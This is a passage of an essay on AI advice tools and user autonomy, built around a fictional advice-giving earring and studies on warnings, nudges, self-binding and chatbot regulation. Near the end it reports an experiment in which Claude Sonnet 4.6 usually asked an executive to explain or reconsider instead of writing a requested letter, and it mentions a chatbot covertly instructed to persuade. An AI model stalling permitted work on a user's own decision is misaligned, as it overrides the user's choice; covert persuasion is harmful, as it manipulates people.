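The warning weakened the influence but didn't remove it. The last row is the most worrying for a wearer who hopes to reconsider later. These people knew how the first form had influenced them, yet they still tended towards its ticked answers on a clean form. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the ticked answers may have led people to think of reasons for choosing them. The choices were hypothetical, though, and the participants were unusually well educated.

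In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* (2018), Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues didn't find that a warning weakened the effect of a preset amount. They gave 498 students €10 each and asked how much they would donate to a climate fund. Students who typed in an amount gave €1.82 on average. Those who saw a button already set to €8 gave €2.95, and those who also read that this amount might influence them gave €3.04.

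Candour may even make influence stronger. *Transparent by choice* reports that people complied more with a default when whoever had set it volunteered its purpose. The earring's first whisper seems to have had a similar effect on the 2026 essayist, who trusts the earring partly because of that candour.

### What the warning has to say

Several governments want AI systems to identify themselves, hoping this will make people more critical of what they read. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The arguments moved people's views by almost 10 points out of 100, and the AI label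 made no significant difference. Other experiments have found that labels do matter. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people in one study were more willing to act on legal advice from an AI than from a lawyer, but only when they didn't know the source.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested two kinds of notice in an experiment with 1,500 British adults, who talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without a notice, the chatbot moved people 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label saying that it was an AI, it moved them 13.1 points. When people saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which were to change their minds with facts and evidence without revealing that it was doing so, it moved them only 6.3 points.

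People learned little from the plain label because nearly everyone in every group, including those who saw no label, recognised that they were talking to an AI. The instructions gave them new information relevant to how far to trust what they heard. Half the effect remained even with the instructions, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people might get used to such notices.

The earring's whisper contains no comparable information. It could say, "I will answer every question until you stop asking yourself any." But this might work less well than the chatbot's instructions, which gave people a reason to distrust its arguments. The earring's advice is always right, so the wearer has no reason to distrust it. She has to resist good advice to keep an ability she doesn't yet miss, which is much harder.

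### Warnings that do harm

Naming a side effect can also help cause it through the nocebo effect, in which a patient feels worse because she expects to. *The Nocebo Effect* (Colloca, 2023) describes a trial of aspirin and another drug for a heart condition, in which only some patients' consent forms mentioned stomach trouble. The rise in stomach symptoms and in people abandoning treatment was six times as large among these patients as among the others. In *Finasteride 5 mg and sexual side effects* (Mondaini, Gontero and colleagues, 2007), men taking a prostate drug reported more sexual side effects if their doctors had mentioned them.

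*Identifying the psychological effects of nocebo education* (Görner, Spotts and Geers, 2024) cites a pooled analysis of 130 experiments in which the average nocebo effect was about half a standard deviation. This doesn't show that every honest warning makes patients ill. *Nocebo effects by providing informed consent in shared decision making?* (Holzhüter and Hamann, 2020) found no significant harm from detailed information, though it had only 51 patients. In one of the 13 experiments reviewed in *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions* (Church, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), psychiatric patients who had heard *less* about their drugs reported more side effects and more often stopped taking them.

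Expecting harm might damage a wearer's confidence, though it can't make her neocortex waste away. If the earring warned her that she would lose the ability to plan, she could take every forgotten appointment as a sign that the loss had begun, and rely on the earring more. No experiment has tested this, but the possibility is a reason to tell her how to keep the ability as well as what she may lose.

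### Tools that ask

A user sees a warning once, before she has formed any habits, but a tool's design affects her every time she uses it. In "Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement" (2020), Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an assistant that helps people with moral questions mainly by requiring more thought from them. Other philosophers had imagined a machine that learns a person's values and tells her which option fits them best. Lara and Deckers thought this would leave her passive, because she wouldn't have to examine her values or work out how they apply. Their assistant would ask what she means by "fair", point out where two of her beliefs conflict, and supply facts she lacks, but leave the conclusion to her.

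The earring told a wearer to keep her promise to her sick uncle and miss the wedding. The Socratic assistant might instead ask whether she would feel bound by the promise if he had forgotten it, and whether she could visit him the day before. She may reach the same answer, but she will also have an idea of what to do about the next promise.

Lara and Deckers described a design but didn't test it. Valdemar Danry and colleagues came closer to a test in "Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me" (2023). They had 204 people judge whether statements about divisive topics were logically sound, with help from an AI system that was always right. The system explained to some participants what was wrong with a statement, and gave others the same information as a question. People recognised more of the flawed statements when it asked than when it explained. This is surprising, since a correct explanation should have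 been enough, and it suggests that people don't always think explanations through. The experiment doesn't show whether they reasoned better a month later.

The chatbot that gave Turkish pupils hints instead of answers worked on a similar principle. But questions are a nuisance when the user is in a hurry, and in an emergency people want to be told directly what is wrong.

### Making the user go first

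Designers can also make the user think before she sees a tool's answer. In "To Trust or to Think" (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to cut the carbohydrates in meals by swapping one ingredient, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to choose before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to see it. These people followed fewer bad suggestions than those who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away, though they still followed many. They tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, so a company that wants good reviews may have little reason to use them.

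Later work has complicated this. In "Who Goes First?" (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. The radiologists agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, if they recorded their own reading before seeing the AI's advice. Such independence is partly a protection when an adviser makes mistakes, but every disagreement with the earring would be the wearer's error, so her independence would make her decisions worse.

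She might accept that drawback if deciding first kept her judgement in practice, but deciding first may not be enough to do that. Gajos and Lena Mamykina (2022) ran three experiments on what people learn from an AI's advice about food. In one, people saw a recommendation and an explanation and then chose. In another, they chose before seeing either. Both groups made better decisions with the help, but neither learned anything measurable. People learned only in the third experiment, where they saw the explanation without a recommendation and had to work out the answer themselves.

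The earring does the reverse. A tool with the same knowledge could tell its user that she slept badly after her last three late dinners and let her decide when to eat.

### Skills and self-made obstacles

Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff (2017) distinguish nudges from "boosts", which teach people a skill they can use wherever they like. One such skill is interpreting medical tests by converting percentages into numbers of people. Suppose 1% of women have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 10 have the disease, and 9 of them test positive. About 89 of the 990 healthy women also test positive. So only 9 of the 98 women who test positive are ill, or about 9%, although many people think a woman with a positive test is probably ill.

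Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer (2001) found that people who learned to count in this way retained the skill better than those who learned to put the percentages into a formula. A boost can also protect people from influence. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2021) had people fill in a short questionnaire about how extraverted they were, which made them up to 26 percentage points better at recognising which advertisements targeted their personality. Reading a description of the trait didn't help, which further suggests that people need to do something with a warning for it to work.

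Someone who has learned a skill keeps it if she loses the tool. But a boost suits problems that have a teachable method, and choosing a husband isn't one of them. A wearer who gave up the earring for a course on decision-making would almost certainly make worse decisions than before.

In a self-nudge, people arrange their own surroundings to make a choice easier or harder, for example by keeping biscuits on a high shelf. Samuli Reijula and Hertwig, who developed the idea, see it as a way for people to use the methods of nudging without anyone else deciding what is good for them. David Grüning and colleagues (2023) studied one sec, an app that makes people wait a few seconds before opening other apps they have selected, then asks whether they still want to continue. The 280 users backed out 36% of the time. After six weeks, they were also trying to open those apps 37% less often. These people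 had chosen to install one sec, and one of the researchers had created it, so the results may overstate its benefits. In a follow-up experiment, the option to back out had a considerable effect, but a message inviting people to reflect seemed to add little.

One of Scott Alexander's first readers imagined magic glasses whose strength the user sets, which gives them a built-in self-nudge. Another reader thought he might use them if they came with some penalty for use. He probably saw that it is easy to turn the strength up a little further when there is no penalty.

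### Asking again, and going without

A better earring would stop before it moved on to breakfasts, and again before it switched to clicks. Each time, it would describe the next stage and continue only if its wearer asked it to. Some medical researchers already work this way. Under "dynamic consent", volunteers who have given blood or tissue for research can use a website to decide about each new study and revise earlier decisions.

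Asking for consent repeatedly fixes the problem that the wearer agreed to advice and got something else. It does less to prevent drift, because each request may look like a small step from the last. Requiring her to spend some time without the earring before she answers would help more. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. These people reported slightly higher well-being than people who had stayed, used Facebook less once they were free to return, and put a lower value on it. Experiencing life without Facebook was enough to change how they used and valued it, without any new information about it.

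A month without the earring would probably be less pleasant than a month without Facebook, and the wearer might be desperate to have it back. But she would learn whether she could still plan a week herself, which she couldn't learn while wearing it. If she could but found it tedious, she could reasonably return to the earring. If she couldn't, she would have discovered the damage while she might still recover.

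These breaks have to begin early, because a wearer who depends on the earring for every movement could not safely try a month without it.

### Two days a week

Self-binding, which means limiting now what you will be able to do later, would protect the user better than a warning. The reader gjm11 set himself a rule that he would follow the earring's advice for a day or two each week, and take a month off after any advice without a plausible rationale. He would commit himself to this rule "by any means at my disposal".

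Suppose the earring tells him to telephone his brother. He remembers that they quarrelled in March, so he can see why, and he calls. Then it tells him to walk home along the canal. He can't think of any reason to, so he takes the earring off, and perhaps misses meeting his future wife there. The rule makes him give up some excellent advice, but it makes him look for the reasons behind the rest. It would also keep him out of the late stage, because he couldn't see the reason for an instruction to contract his biceps by a third.

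The word "plausible" is the weak part, because people are good at finding reasons for things they didn't decide. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes they used a conjuring trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps, and many explained in detail why they preferred a face they hadn't chosen. After a year of good advice, gjm11 might find a rationale for almost anything.

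Oberman's formula for growing reliance gives a rough idea of how much the days off would help. Let reliance mean the share of the advice that gjm11 follows without looking for a rationale, and let each round be a day. With the same invented rates as before, a day with the earring turns a reliance of e into 0.98e + 0.10(1 − e), and a day without it turns e into 0.98e. After many weeks, his reliance settles into these patterns:

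| Days worn each week | When he puts it on | When he takes it off |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Someone who wears the earring two days a week still ends up following more than half of its advice unchecked. A month without it would lower that share from 0.63 to about 0.34. The month off that gjm11 set as the penalty for unexplained advice would therefore restore more of his independence than his weekly rest does, and he might do well to take one every year even if the earring gives no unexplained advice.

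He also needs a way to keep the rule when he no longer feels like it. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose contents they would lose unless they passed a nicotine test six months later. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who didn't, and the difference was still there after a year. Self-binding seems to help some people who choose it, but only 11% of the smokers accepted the offer. gjm11 could more simply give the earring to his sister from Monday to Friday, as long as she didn't wear it herself.

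### Reminders required by law

Legislators have so far relied mostly on reminders. New York and California both regulate companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar notice where a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user every three hours to take a break. Both laws require operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

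The experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gives little reason to expect that notices saying a tool is a machine will do much to protect users against influence. Nearly all the participants already knew they were dealing with a machine, and being reminded every three hours wouldn't help someone who knows that. Repetition may also make the notices less effective. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings and found a large drop in visual processing by the second viewing.

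California's reminder to take a break is more promising because it suggests something to do. But a teenager can dismiss it and keep talking, whereas the app one sec at least makes its users wait.

### What developers say they want

Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude (2026) says that Claude shouldn't encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. It says that reliance the person "would endorse on reflection" is acceptable, such as when someone wants a piece of code but doesn't want to learn to write it. The case is different if the user has said she wants to improve her own abilities. The constitution also says that Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives, even risky ones, and shouldn't be condescending about their ability to make them.

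OpenAI's Model Spec takes a similar approach. The assistant may push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but it should respect her final decision. It shouldn't pursue its own agenda or moralise. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on real-world ties, which discourages behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

These documents describe what the makers intend, but models don't always behave that way. Yang had six models spend ten rounds discussing whether an executive had been right to remove a senior employee. The executive then asked for a letter that went against the direction the conversation had taken. GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only 4 of 45, and in most of the others it first asked the executive to explain or reconsider. Whom to employ seems to be the sort of decision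 both companies want to leave to the user.

### Help that a tool withholds

There is a dilemma behind these policies. A woman who is learning Italian might ask her assistant to translate an email to her landlord in Rome. Refusing so that she will practise is paternalistic, but if the assistant translates every email she asks about, she may live in Rome for ten years without learning to write one.

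Anthropic's standard of what she would endorse on reflection is a sensible attempt to avoid both. It works well when the answer is obvious, as with the person who only wants some code. In harder cases, the assistant has to guess what she would think on reflection and act on that guess instead of on what she said, and she has less need to reflect the more often it guesses right.

The assistant could ask the user before acting. In Yang's experiment with human participants, when people requested a cancellation letter, one version of the assistant asked whether they wanted to hear its view first or go straight ahead. Although this is a respectful way to interrupt, only 60.7% of these people sent the letter, compared with 88.3% when the assistant simply wrote it. Some of those who didn't send it may have had good second thoughts, while others may just have lost momentum. Being asked about every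 email would be unbearable, so the assistant would have to judge which requests matter enough to ask about.

Limits that the user sets in advance seem to offer better protection than a warning. One of the public reports that Yang collected came from a programmer who had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because the programmer wanted to learn how the program fitted together. When the programmer later asked for a complete section anyway, the assistant declined, citing only the programmer's rule, and the programmer was delighted. The assistant had withheld help without deciding for itself what was good for the programmer.

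It matters whose idea the limit was, just as it matters whether a man's friend hides his cigarettes because he asked her to. But the programmer's delight made that case easy. Derek Parfit (1973) described a harder one. A young Russian nobleman expects to inherit a great estate and means to give it to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals as he gets older, so he signs a document that gives away the land and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. If she refuses, she stays loyal to the young man he was by overriding what he wants now.

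The woman in Rome could be in the same position. In January she tells her assistant never to translate for her. In June she gets a letter threatening eviction and asks for help, and refusing would be absurd. She might also have decided, after careful thought, that she no longer cares about Italian. A rule she can't change treats her January self as her guardian, but a rule she can drop as soon as it becomes inconvenient does little to limit her.

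A delay solves much of this. British gambling companies let customers limit their deposits. Customers can lower their limit immediately, but to raise it they have to wait at least 24 hours and then confirm. An assistant could treat the rule about Italian the same way. The user could tighten it at any time, but if she asked to loosen it, the assistant would wait a day and then do so if she still wanted it. For evictions, she could name a friend in advance, in January, who may lift the rule at once.

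With such a delay, a limit the user chose avoids the dilemma about as well as anything could. The assistant always follows her instructions, and she can change them whenever her new wish lasts longer than a day. But she has to know which abilities she wants to keep. She might protect her Italian and her arithmetic but not think to protect her ability to comfort a friend until she had lost it. The assistant could help by asking at the start what she wants to keep doing herself, and asking again after each period without its help.

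Advance limits don't help people who never set any, and the example of the Philippine smokers suggests that most people won't. Some won't get round to it, so a designer could give everyone modest limits by default and let them opt out. Others, like the 2026 essayist, may understand what they stand to lose and still want the earring every day, with no delays or months off. Imposing limits on them would be hard paternalism.
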